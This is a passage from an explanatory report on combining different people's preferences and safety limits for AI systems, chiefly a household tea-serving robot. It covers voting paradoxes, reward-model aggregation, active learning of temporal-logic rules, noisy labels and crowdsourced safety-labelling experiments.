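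Majority vote labels 80 trips safe. The grandmother has flagged 20 of those, so her estimated false-alarm rate is 25 per cent, while the parents appear never to err. Recalculating the labels with these rates changes nothing, so the procedure stops. Her 25 per cent comes from having a lower tolerance for risk than the parents. If the grandfather shared her standard and took the father's place, the mother would appear to miss half of the unsafe trips.

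*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels", and *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) warns that discounting raters in this way can push aside unusual but internally consistent views. An engineer can check for that consistency. The grandmother's extra flags all fall between half a metre and two metres, whereas a careless person's would be scattered over all distances.

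Some odd patterns are mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled individual raters' safety labels for chatbot answers and found that some raters had judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the last reply. Clearer instructions would correct that, but they would not persuade the grandmother to accept half a metre.

### Three people, three policies and no winner

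Suppose the family now has to choose a policy for serving tea while the child is in the living room. Under "wait", the robot stays in the kitchen until she leaves. Under "detour", it carries an open cup round the sofa, past the grandmother's chair. Under "lid", it takes the straight route past the child with a lidded cup.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, who wants the tea far from the child | Wait | Detour | Lid |
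| Father, who wants it hot but distrusts lids | Detour | Lid | Wait |
| Grandmother, who wants the robot away from her chair | Lid | Wait | Detour |

Wait beats detour by two votes to one, detour beats lid by two to one, and lid beats wait by two to one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they vote on two policies and then put the winner against the remaining one, the order of voting decides the result. If the first vote is wait against detour, lid wins overall, and if it is detour against lid, wait wins.

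A cost model trained on these comparisons would give all three policies the same cost, because each wins half of its comparisons. An engineer who saw only the costs would think the family didn't mind which policy the robot followed.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that keep the pairwise results instead of reducing them to one score. One of these, the maximal lottery, chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that a majority does not, on average, prefer any other option or mixture of options. Here it would pick each policy a third of the time. That treats the three adults equally, and it may be a good solution for a chatbot answering a contested question. With a robot, though, chance would decide each day whether it carries hot tea past the child or the grandmother.

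### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting method can remove this difficulty altogether. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what he asked of a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for any rankings that people might submit.
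- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

With three or more options, the only methods that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, which follow one person's preferences whatever the others want. Engineers therefore have to give up one of the conditions, and they usually give up the last. Not every vote will go wrong, though, since many sets of rankings contain no cycle.

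Under the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by rank, adding a third option can reverse the result between the other two. Suppose five residents of a care home choose between a detour and a straight route, and the detour wins by three votes to two. Someone then adds a second straight route, nearly identical to the first but slightly worse. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second. The three residents who prefer the detour rank it first, the original straight route second and the new one last. The other two rank the original straight route first, the new one second and the detour last. The original straight route now beats the detour by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about those two routes.

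Giving up the condition also leaves many methods to choose from, and they can give completely different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA.

| Method | How it decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C has 25 points, B has 24 and A has 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
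| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, and the method drops the narrowest, A over B | B |

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. If people rate each option from 0 to 10 and the group orders the options by average rating, the first three conditions hold and nobody is a dictator. The fourth holds only in a weaker form, because the group's order of two options depends on how people rate those two, not just on how they order them. But averaging treats one person's 6 as meaning the same as another's, and people can gain by exaggerating. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, two people rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If she reports 3, the average is 5, but she can lower it to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. The median, or middle rating, is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0.

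Medians work especially well for questions with a single scale, such as how far the robot should stay from people. Suppose three people want half a metre, one metre and two metres, and each likes a distance less the further it is from their own. The median, one metre, then beats every other distance in a majority vote, and no cycle can arise. An engineer can therefore avoid some cycles by asking for a distance instead of a ranking of whole policies, though one metre is still too close for the person who needs two.

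### Why pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

Standard training methods already apply a voting rule, whether or not engineers chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many people's comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, which they define as the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over its possible opponents.

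Training adjusts each option's score until its predicted average win rate matches the observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score.

Pooling people's comparisons does little harm when people differ only by random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average benefit if people vary in the same way for every option and the distribution of that variation is not too unusual in shape. Pooling can do serious harm when a few people have far more at stake than the rest. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave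 the grants out. Suppose leaving them out benefits nine students in ten by 1 point each and costs the tenth 20 points. The average benefit falls by 1.1 points, but students prefer the answer without the grants in 90 per cent of comparisons.

Average ratings would reveal the loss, but even an unlimited number of comparisons might not, because comparisons leave out how much each person cares. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against simply deferring to whoever feels most strongly.

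They propose learning a range of scores for each option, so that disagreement remains visible. To test this, they pooled comparisons in which some people had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. A standard model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A model that learned ranges and judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Judging by the bottom of the range works much like a soft veto, since one group's strong objection is enough to give an answer a low score.

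Borda counts are also sensitive to which options people see, as the extra straight route showed. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and they describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives. A robot's recordings would also contain many near-copies of the same trip. To apply the correction, an engineer would have to decide when two trips count as similar, and trips that look alike on a map may differ in whether the cup had a lid.

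### When training overrides a unanimous answer

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested standard training against two basic requirements, or axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the learned model ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a ranking without cycles, and the model can express that ranking, the model reproduces it. They proved that standard training can violate both axioms when the model scores each option by a fixed weighted sum of its features.

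Their proof carries over easily to the robot. Suppose the model's only inputs are a trip's speed and its clearance from the child. Two family members value speed and clearance equally, and the third only wants the robot to go slowly. The three compare trip A (speed 2, clearance 1), trip B (1, 1) and trip C (0, 0), all measured from a common baseline. The first two people rank them ABC and the third ranks them CBA. The best fit to these rankings spaces the three scores evenly. Scoring trips by speed alone gives this spacing, so training puts all the weight on speed and none on clearance.

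We can now add a trip that is slightly slower than C and gains a little more clearance than it loses in speed. All three people prefer it to C, but a model that rewards only speed ranks it below C. The full proof also adds near-copies of A and B so that the new trip doesn't shift the balance of the data. The model ranks the two trips wrongly even though the unanimous preference is in the data, because the difference between them is tiny, while the family's disputes involve large differences and dominate the fit.

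A more flexible model does not always prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that it can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also found that if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and are all equally large, simple weighted models respect unanimity under suitable assumptions, although they can still go against a consistent majority. For the robot, even coverage would require including trips that differ only in clearance.

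Ge and colleagues propose enforcing every unanimous preference first and then ranking the options, as far as the model allows, by how many others each one beats by majority. They present this as a theoretical result. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that engineers can run on real data, including data with cycles, and reports fewer violations than with standard training. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity is rare among thousands of raters. However, it is common in a family of three, so failing to respect it matters more for a household robot than for a public chatbot.

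### How much comparisons can cost people on average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much benefit people can lose when a policy is learned from comparisons alone. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit people would get from the best possible policy to the average benefit they get from the learned one. They assumed that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with a number β for how reliably they choose what is better for them.

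If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1) for some population. At β = 5, a person picks the best possible outcome over the worst 99.3 per cent of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. The bound rises as people become more reliable, because people who always choose the same way show which outcome they prefer but not by how much. Training towards a maximal lottery achieves the best possible bound. Standard reward learning has at least about twice as much distortion when β is large, and more still when the trained model has to stay close to the original.

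Asking each person a second question can help a great deal. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison each, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in the population. In a household, the second question takes almost no extra effort, but it helps only if the engineer keeps each person's answers together instead of pooling them.

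### Whose limit the robot should obey

None of these results settles whose tolerance should count. Majority voting gives everyone an equal say and prevents one person's whim from stopping the robot, but the people who outvote the grandmother would not be the ones burned. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) lists this "tyranny of the majority" among the risks of letting the public decide how machines should act. *Venire* (2024), which concerns the moderation of online communities, reports a similar argument that majority labels can reinforce the views of dominant social groups.

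A *veto* protects anyone who might be hurt, and suits harms that nobody can undo. But the robot does less with each person added. If five people each wrongly and independently flag 10 per cent of safe trips, the robot would refuse 41 per cent of them. Refusing is also not always the safer choice. A milder version gives a lone objection extra weight without making it final, as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests for offensive language.

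*Weighting votes by exposure* gives the most say to the people most likely to be hurt. The German guidelines for automated vehicles, which Awad and colleagues discuss, come close to this idea. Under them, people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it, although the official explanation adds that the driver's wellbeing can't come last either. In the household, the child's vote would carry the most weight, and someone would have to cast it for her. But exposure depends on the policy. The detour endangers the grandmother and the straight route endangers the child, so the weights change with the option under discussion, and whoever estimates the risks largely decides the vote. Exposure can also be hard to recognise. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a program that predicted which group an offensive text targeted was most likely to miss racial groups.

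With *separate limits for each user*, the robot could pass half a metre from the father and two metres from the grandmother, and neither would have to persuade the other. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) showed that this is feasible for people without technical training. Thirty participants explained their views to a chat program, 21 on what makes an agent respectful and 9 on ethical choices by self-driving cars. Their definitions varied widely, and the resulting individual models matched each person's judgements better than the baseline systems. Separate limits work well when the person who sets a limit also bears the risk, but they fail when one trip endangers several people. They would also let a careless parent set a low standard for a child.

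A *common floor with personal limits above it* deals with the careless parent. The floor is a minimum level of protection that no user can lower, and each person may ask for more. If R_i is the risk that an action poses to person i, the robot may act only if

R_i(s,a) ≤ min(τ_floor, τ_i) for every person i present

where τ_floor is the most risk that anyone may face and τ_i is the most that person i accepts. The mother could forbid all hot drinks near her daughter, but she could not allow an open cup over her head.

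Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, studied a related system that can serve groups differently but must stay within a fixed distance of a common reference policy. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same treatment. Their bound limits only how far the system departs from the reference, so a safety floor would also need a limit on harm.

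The floor seems the best of these arrangements for a home, because it protects the child without making the adults agree on everything. The main objection is that a regulator, a standards body or a panel of the public still has to set it, and would face the same choice between majority and veto. Personal limits can also combine to leave the robot no permitted route. If the grandmother is sitting in a narrow room and wants the robot to stay two metres away, it cannot serve tea to anyone there. The robot should then tell the family which limit is blocking it and let the grandmother decide whether to relax that limit.

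## Simulation studies: learning safety rules from artificial users

To check whether a program has learned the right safety rule, an engineer has to know the rule. A mother cannot state her rule about hot tea in a form a computer can check, so most researchers write a rule themselves and replace her with a second program that applies it. They can then measure exactly how much the learned rule differs from the intended one, and repeat the test as often as they like.

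The other reason for using artificial users is cost. Li and colleagues used programmed answers in their robot and driving tests, and describe this as standard practice because questioning people throughout a simulation would be far too expensive. They allowed each method 20,000 queries, which would take one person about 56 hours to answer at ten seconds per query.

Tests with simulated users are good at exposing bad methods, because a method that can't find the rule from perfect answers is unlikely to find it from the answers of a distracted parent. Success is harder to interpret, because a simulated user always has a definite rule, which a person may not, and never tires or misreads a recording unless a researcher programs it to.

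### Asking only about disagreements

Roy and Huang published a method in November 2026 that learns a temporal logic rule from a user who never sees a formula. It works as follows:

1. The user labels a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every rule up to a certain length that fits those labels, and takes one of the shortest as its working rule.
3. It compares the working rule with a rival from the list and looks for a trace that one rule allows and the other forbids. If no such trace exists, the two rules mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
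4. Otherwise, the user labels the trace. Her answer always contradicts one of the two rules. If it contradicts the working rule, the rival takes over.
5. The program deletes every other rule that doesn't fit the new label and returns to step 3. It stops when no remaining rival differs from the working rule.

For their pickup-and-delivery robot, the table shows how three possible rules judge three of the traces that the simulated user labelled.

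| Trace | User's label | "Deliver at some point" | "After each pickup, deliver later" | "After each pickup, deliver before the next pickup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, then deliver | Acceptable | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pick up and deliver in the same instant | Unacceptable | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Pick up, pick up again, then deliver | Unacceptable | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

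The label on the simultaneous pickup and delivery eliminates "deliver at some point", and the label on the double pickup eliminates "deliver later", which leaves the rule the user wanted.

The program can also ask for a hint in plain language, for example by asking whether a requirement is missing. In one example, the simulated user replied that the object should be delivered after a pickup, and the program first searched rules that include this requirement. It needed 16 labels with the hint and 20 without, counting the two it started from. Roy and Huang translated the hint into logic themselves, so the example doesn't show how well a program would translate an owner's words.

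### Thirty-six rules, all found

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target rules, with five runs for each. Twenty rules applied to free traces, in which three events could happen in any order or combination. The other 16 applied in set environments (an office, a taxi route and two puzzles with a key and a locked door), where the simulated user labelled only traces that could occur there. After ten starting labels, the program needed an average of 6.2 further queries over free traces and 2.5 in the environments. It found the right rule in all 180 runs.

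Longer rules needed more labels. Roy and Huang measure length by counting a rule's events and logical operators, so the pickup rule has length seven. Over free traces, rules of length two needed 10.6 labels in total and rules of length seven needed 20.9, with a maximum of 32. For the longest rules, the program sorted through as many as 5.1 million candidates in about eight seconds. Allowing one more part produced 31.4 million candidates in one run, which took over a minute, so a household rule with several exceptions could soon become too long to learn this way.

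Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidates, so narrowing 5.1 million to one would take about 22 answers. The true minimum is lower because many candidates mean the same thing, but 21 labels still leave few spare answers that could reveal a mistake.

The guarantee that the program finds the right rule depends on these conditions:

- The right rule is on the list. In the tests, Roy and Huang set the maximum length one above the true length, which an engineer would not know for a real user.
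- The program compares its working rule with every rival. When it stopped after finding no difference from the three highest-ranked rivals, it succeeded in 92 of 100 free runs and only 40 of 80 environment runs, and saved fewer than four labels on average.
- The program finds a trace that separates two rules whenever one exists.
- Every label is correct.
- The program doesn't exclude rules because of a wrong hint.

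A rule learned in a fixed environment matches the intended one only on traces that can occur there. In the taxi environment, for example, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent, because the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. Likewise, in a home without stairs, a program could not distinguish "never carry tea near the child" from "never carry tea near the child except on the stairs". The difference would matter if the family moved to a home with stairs.

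Random checks are poor at finding such differences. Roy and Huang tested each rule from the shortened procedure on 60 fresh random traces. The checks exposed all 44 wrong rules over free traces, but only 3 of the 135 wrong rules in the environments. The wrong rules they missed erred on at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of random traces, but for a household robot those could be the traces in which the child runs into the hall.

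### What one wrong label does

Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work, but their experiments with wrong hints give some idea of the danger of mistaken input. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16 per cent, and wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival rules to compare first. When it used wrong hints to exclude rules, it found the right rule in only 54 to 74 per cent of runs, because it had no reliable way to bring an excluded rule back.

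A wrong label also excludes the right rule. Suppose the user glances away and marks the double pickup as acceptable. The program deletes the rule she wanted and keeps "deliver later", which lets the robot collect three cups of tea before delivering any. Even if all her later answers are correct, the program can only choose among wrong rules.

The program also gives no warning, because both rules in a comparison fit all the earlier labels. Whichever way the user answers, one of the two still fits all her labels, so the list never becomes empty and the program finishes as usual with a rule that agrees with every label.

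The chance of avoiding this depends on how often the user is right. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she makes none is her accuracy multiplied by itself once per label:

| Accuracy of each label | No mistake in 16 labels | No mistake in 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.5% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 44.0% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 85.1% | 81.8% |

A user would need to label each trace correctly 99.7 per cent of the time to have a 95 per cent chance of labelling 16 traces without a mistake. Even 90 per cent accuracy may be optimistic, judging by the online workers in Mandel and colleagues' first trial. The program also chooses traces on which the remaining rules disagree, and people may well find these harder to label than ordinary ones. It favours short traces, which should help a little.

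More random checks would not solve the problem, because a user who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree with a perfect rule on all 60 test traces less than once in 500 attempts.

### Lowering a rule's odds instead of deleting it

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, asking 16 questions three times each takes 48 answers and gives only a 63 per cent chance that every majority is correct. Asking each question five times raises the chance to 87 per cent but takes 80 answers. The true chances are probably lower, because someone who misreads a recording once may well misread it again.

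Another remedy is to accept a rule that doesn't fit every label. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes methods that choose the rule with the smallest share of misclassified examples. In one of these, by Gaglione and colleagues, a standard logic solver must produce a well-formed rule but may break some of the labels if it can't satisfy them all. This works when there are plenty of examples. After only 16 labels chosen by Roy and Huang's method, though, some rule always fits all of them, including the incorrect label, so choosing the rule with the fewest errors would select that rule over the right one.

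A program can also keep every rule and adjust its probability. For a user who is right 90 per cent of the time on any trace, each rule's weight would be

weight = starting weight × 0.9^(labels that fit) × 0.1^(labels that don't fit)

Suppose "deliver later" and "deliver before the next pickup" start with equal weight, and the user wrongly accepts the double pickup. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. If the user correctly labels two more traces on which the rules disagree, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the right one. Deleting rules that conflict with a label would have permanently removed the right rule after the first mistake.

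Probabilities also let the robot be careful while it is unsure. After the user's mistake, the chance that a double pickup is acceptable is 90 per cent, so a robot that must be 99 per cent sure before it acts would still refuse.

This approach would require roughly twice as many labels, perhaps 30 instead of 16, because an answer from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an answer that is always right. It would still need far fewer labels than asking every question five times. Statisticians call this kind of updating Bayesian inference. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026), Papadimitriou and Brown used it in 2024 to infer constraints from comparisons of demonstrations.

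It seems clearly better than deletion for human users, but it depends on a reasonable estimate of their accuracy. It also can't correct a consistent misunderstanding. If the user always reads "deliver" as "arrive at the door", more answers will increase the program's confidence in the wrong rule.

### Learning the size of rare accidents

In March 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a way to learn a cost model from comparisons and labels, as Safe RLHF does. They argue that the standard model used in Safe RLHF underestimates the average cost because it assigns too low a cost to the few runs that are much worse than the rest. These runs occur because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another soon afterwards.

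Li and colleagues address this problem with a "dead zone" above the limit. In the standard model, a run labelled unsafe should have a cost c above zero. They aim for a cost above a positive number δ instead, by changing that label's part of the training error from −log σ(c) to −log σ(c − δ). With δ = 1, an unsafe run that currently scores 1 has an error of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and training pushes its score upwards almost twice as hard. They also add a term that favours widely spread scores, which gives the robot a clearer signal about what to change.

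The programmed user answered 18,000 of the 20,000 queries before the robot's training and 2,000 during it. The program adjusts δ during training to bring the share of runs that the model scores as unsafe closer to the share labelled unsafe.

In three of the test tasks, a simulated robot had to move around obstacles. The table gives the average number of safety violations per run, followed by the reward.

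| Task and limit on violations | True costs supplied | Li and colleagues | Standard model | RLSF, an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal (20) | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push an object (35) | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Press a button (40) | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

Li and colleagues' method also met the limit in three tasks where simulated walking robots had to obey a speed limit. The standard model exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. In two driving simulations, the new method stayed within the limit but the standard model did not. RLSF was safe but so cautious that it achieved little.

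The button task shows why engineers shouldn't judge a cost model only by how well it predicts labels. The standard model classified 82 per cent of runs correctly and the new one 80 per cent, yet the robot trained with the standard model exceeded the limit by more than ten violations per run.

These experiments differ from household use. No parent would accept the benchmark's limit of 20 violations per run. The runs that the programmed user labelled before training came from a robot trained with the true costs, which a household would not have. Only a small language-model test used human labels, which came from Safe RLHF's data. In that test, an AI judge preferred the new method's answers to the starting model's for harmlessness 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF's answers.

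Li and colleagues did test wrong labels, but they reported only how far the learned costs were from the true ones. In the goal task, this distance rose from 16.8 with perfect labels to 36.8 with 10 per cent noise and 82.8 with 30 per cent. The standard model's distance at 30 per cent was 79.6, so the new method had lost its advantage. These distances don't measure how many more violations the robot would commit. In the blocked-road driving task, for example, the two models' distances were almost equal with perfect labels, at 5.9 and 6.0, but only the new method kept the car within its limit.

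### Safety that nobody labels

In a May 2026 paper, Lin and Brown ask whether a program can learn about safety from comparisons that never mention it. Suppose some people want a robot to hurry to the kitchen and others want it to go slowly to the nursery, but all of them dislike trips that pass close to the child. When they compare trips, they will disagree about speed and destination but agree that the robot should keep away from the child.

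An engineer could train one reward model on everyone's comparisons and add its score to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown show that, with unlimited data, this model ranks safe trips above unsafe ones if everyone cares more about avoiding danger than about anything else. But the model also learns the majority's goals. If most people want the robot to go to the kitchen, the added score will reward it for going there even when its new task is in the garden.

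Their method learns whole behaviours instead. The program infers what kind of goal a user has from a set of that user's comparisons, and learns a skill for each kind. For a new task, a second program chooses which skill to use at each moment and trains only on the new task's reward. If every skill avoids the child, any mixture of them should too.

Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid dangerous areas or obey speed limits. Programmed users supplied at least 160,000 comparisons for each task, which would take one person about eleven weeks of full-time work at ten seconds each. Averaged over the tasks, robots trained with two versions of the method committed 2 and 3 per cent as many violations as a robot that pursued only the task reward. These robots earned 92 and 93 per cent of the reward of a robot trained with the true safety penalty. Robots trained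 with the pooled reward model added at equal weight committed 5 per cent as many violations and earned 82 per cent of the reward, measured against the same two baselines.

Asking about safety separately worked better still. A model trained on comparisons that concerned only safety left 1 per cent of the violations and earned slightly more than the robot with the true penalty. The new method is therefore most useful when engineers already have mixed comparisons and can't go back to the people who made them. It was weakest in the task most like a living room, where hazards appeared in new places in every run and its two versions left 7 and 17 per cent of the violations.

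When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, violations rose but the task reward hardly changed. An engineer who checked only the robot's task performance could easily miss the rise in violations. Safety also worsened when each set held fewer comparisons, even when the total number of comparisons stayed the same. A small set may compare only dangerous trips, and the program can then mistake the less dangerous trips for behaviour the user wants.

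The programmed users agreed about danger because Lin and Brown gave them all the same penalty. The researchers call it an open question whether real people's comparisons contain such agreement. Their analysis also considers users who recognise the same dangers but tolerate different amounts of risk. These users share only the most permissive person's limit. If the father accepts a robot half a metre away and the grandmother needs two metres, the robot can be relied on to learn only to stay at least half a metre from her chair.

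## Experiments: labelling cases, writing rules and reading them

Unlike simulated users, real people misread trips, rules and sometimes the question. Researchers have measured how often this happens in three tasks that a robot's owner might face: labelling single actions, writing rules, and judging whether a finished rule is good enough. Nearly all the questions had right answers, so the scores mostly measure whether people answered correctly, not how much risk they would accept.

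### Which hints are safe to show a child

The most detailed experiments on labelling concern a mathematics game, Riddle Books, which more than 350,000 people have played. Primary-school children turn word problems into diagrams and can press a button for a hint. Educators had written about 100 new hints, each for one half-finished diagram, and the developers wanted an AI system to choose among them in about 540 situations. A hint that helps with one diagram can be false or misleading for another. But when the developers showed each hint only in the situation it was written for, the results were poor, probably because the system had too little freedom.

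Mandel and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to decide where each hint was safe. A worker saw a child's diagram and a hint, and answered "yes" if the hint applied. The first author then judged the "yes" answers without knowing which version of the task they came from. Nobody judged the "no" answers, so the results show how often a "yes" was right but not how many good hints the workers rejected.

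In the basic version, 27 per cent of the "safe" answers were right, perhaps partly because the filter on workers was weak. Each task contained one gold question, which paired a hint with the diagram it was written for, so the right answer was always "yes". These questions require no extra work from the experts, but a worker who clicks "yes" every time will pass.

More training did not help. Some workers got eight explained examples instead of three in their first task, and 25 per cent of their "safe" answers were right. Mandel and colleagues suggest that these workers may have mistaken the task for a training exercise, or that some workers cannot be trained for it, perhaps because they are distracted or short of time.

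"Fake gold" worked better, at least at first. The program sometimes replaced the hint with a message to the worker, such as praise and a count of the questions left. No child should see such a message as a hint, so the right answer is "no" for every diagram. The program excluded workers who answered "yes", which raised precision to 61 per cent in the first experiment.

| Experiment | Version of the task | "Safe" answers | Workers | Precision |
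|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 37 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 | Extra tutorials | 28 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | Fake gold | 9 | 6 | 61% |
| 2 | Fake gold | 23 | 14 | 30% |
| 2 | Fake gold, reason required for "safe" | 15 | 9 | 87% |
| 3 | Fake gold, reason required for "safe" | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 3 | Fake gold, reason required for both answers | 37 | 17 | 45% |
| 4 | Fake gold | 269 (98 judged) | 26 | 24% |
| 4 | Rules built from menus | 1,246 (102 judged) | 7 | 41% |

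The 61 per cent figure comes from nine answers. Mandel and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047 for the difference from the basic version, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.) That value fits six right answers out of nine, which would be 67 per cent, not 61. With five right answers, the p-value would have been about 0.13, so whether the result counts as significant depends on a single answer, judged by a single person.

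Fake gold alone then scored 30 and 24 per cent, close to the original baseline. Mandel and colleagues suspected that automated programs had started posing as workers. They did not rerun the basic version, so nobody can tell whether fake gold had stopped helping or the workers had got worse.

### A written reason for every "safe"

In the second experiment, some workers had to justify each "yes", but not each "no", in at least eight words. The program rejected explanations that were too simply written. Precision was 87 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for fake gold alone. Two other changes, a "skip" button and showing the same diagram throughout a task, appeared to help less.

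The third experiment compared this method with the more common practice of asking for a reason whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Precision was 73 per cent when only "yes" needed a reason and 45 per cent when both answers did, but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference in the share of "yes" answers was much clearer, with 10.3 per cent when only "yes" needed a reason and 32.5 per cent when both answers did.

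Out of 100 answers, workers who explained only "yes" gave about 7.5 right permissions and 2.8 wrong ones, while workers who explained both answers gave about 14.6 and 17.9. Asking for a reason only for "yes" therefore removed about five-sixths of the wrong permissions and half of the right ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong permission does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, as is surely the case with hot tea near a toddler.

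The method probably works partly by making people think and partly by making "no" the easier answer for anyone in a hurry. Across both experiments, 21 of 26 "safe" answers (81 per cent) were right. If the answers were independent, the true figure probably lies between about 62 and 91 per cent. This is the most promising result in the series because it held up when the researchers repeated it, but about one "safe" answer in five was still wrong. The workers also labelled for only a few minutes, whereas an owner who had to write eight words each time they wanted a cup of tea might soon switch the question off. The method therefore seems better suited to setting up a robot than to approving each trip.

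### How far ahead people look

Someone who labels a single action safe, such as putting the cup on the low table, could mean that nothing bad happens at that moment or that nothing bad will follow. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, tested which meaning people choose. In their study, 299 online workers played a simple driving game, then judged in eight situations whether it was safe for a self-driving car to move in a given direction.

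Most people considered what would happen after the car's next move. Only 1 to 2 per cent called it safe to enter a one-way road that ended in a roadblock, although the car would not crash immediately. When the road led to a junction where every exit meant a crash, 3 to 6 per cent called the move safe. In each group, 40 to 45 per cent gave the long-term answer to all six questions that had a definite answer, and nobody consistently judged only the immediate result.

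Participants had trouble when the danger was further off. In one situation, the car would reach a junction where only one exit avoided an immediate crash, but that exit led to a second junction with no way out. A crash was certain, yet 40 to 51 per cent called the first move safe.

Workers also made little distinction between large and small risks. Between 25 and 39 per cent called a move safe when it carried a 25 per cent chance of a crash, compared with 38 to 46 per cent when the chance was 1.2 per cent. Working out the smaller figure required multiplying several probabilities, which few people do in their heads.

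Who stood to lose from a wrong "safe" label made little difference. One group lost part of its own bonus for each such mistake, another believed that the next worker would lose money, and the third was protecting only an imaginary car. This result is mildly encouraging for robots that will mostly endanger people other than their owners.

If owners think like these workers, they will probably judge it unsafe for the robot to put down the tea and leave the room, even if a question mentions only putting down the tea. But the workers could see the game's whole road map on one screen, while the owner has to imagine where the child will go next.

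### Rules built from menus

About 100 hints and 540 situations make about 54,000 pairs, too many to label one at a time. For their fourth experiment, Mandel and colleagues built a page where workers wrote a rule for each hint by choosing from menus. Each rule began with "The action applies to", followed by "all states", "no states" or "a state if". Choosing "a state if" opened more menus with eight kinds of condition, such as whether the larger value in the diagram was a bracket. Workers could join conditions with "and" and "or". Mandel and colleagues proved that the menus can express every logical combination of these conditions, up to a limit on length.

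Workers could press a button at any time to see one diagram that their rule included and one that it excluded. The program discarded the work of anyone whose rule excluded the diagram the educator had written the hint for. This check catches rules that are too strict, but a rule that allows the hint everywhere would pass.

The researchers spent about $109 on each method. Rules yielded 1,246 pairs marked as safe, with 41 per cent precision, and single cases yielded 269, with 24 per cent precision. If the judged samples were typical, about 510 of the rules' permissions were right and 735 wrong, compared with about 65 right and 204 wrong for single cases. A rule applies both its author's good judgement and her mistakes to many pairs, so a method with higher precision can still produce more dangerous permissions in total.

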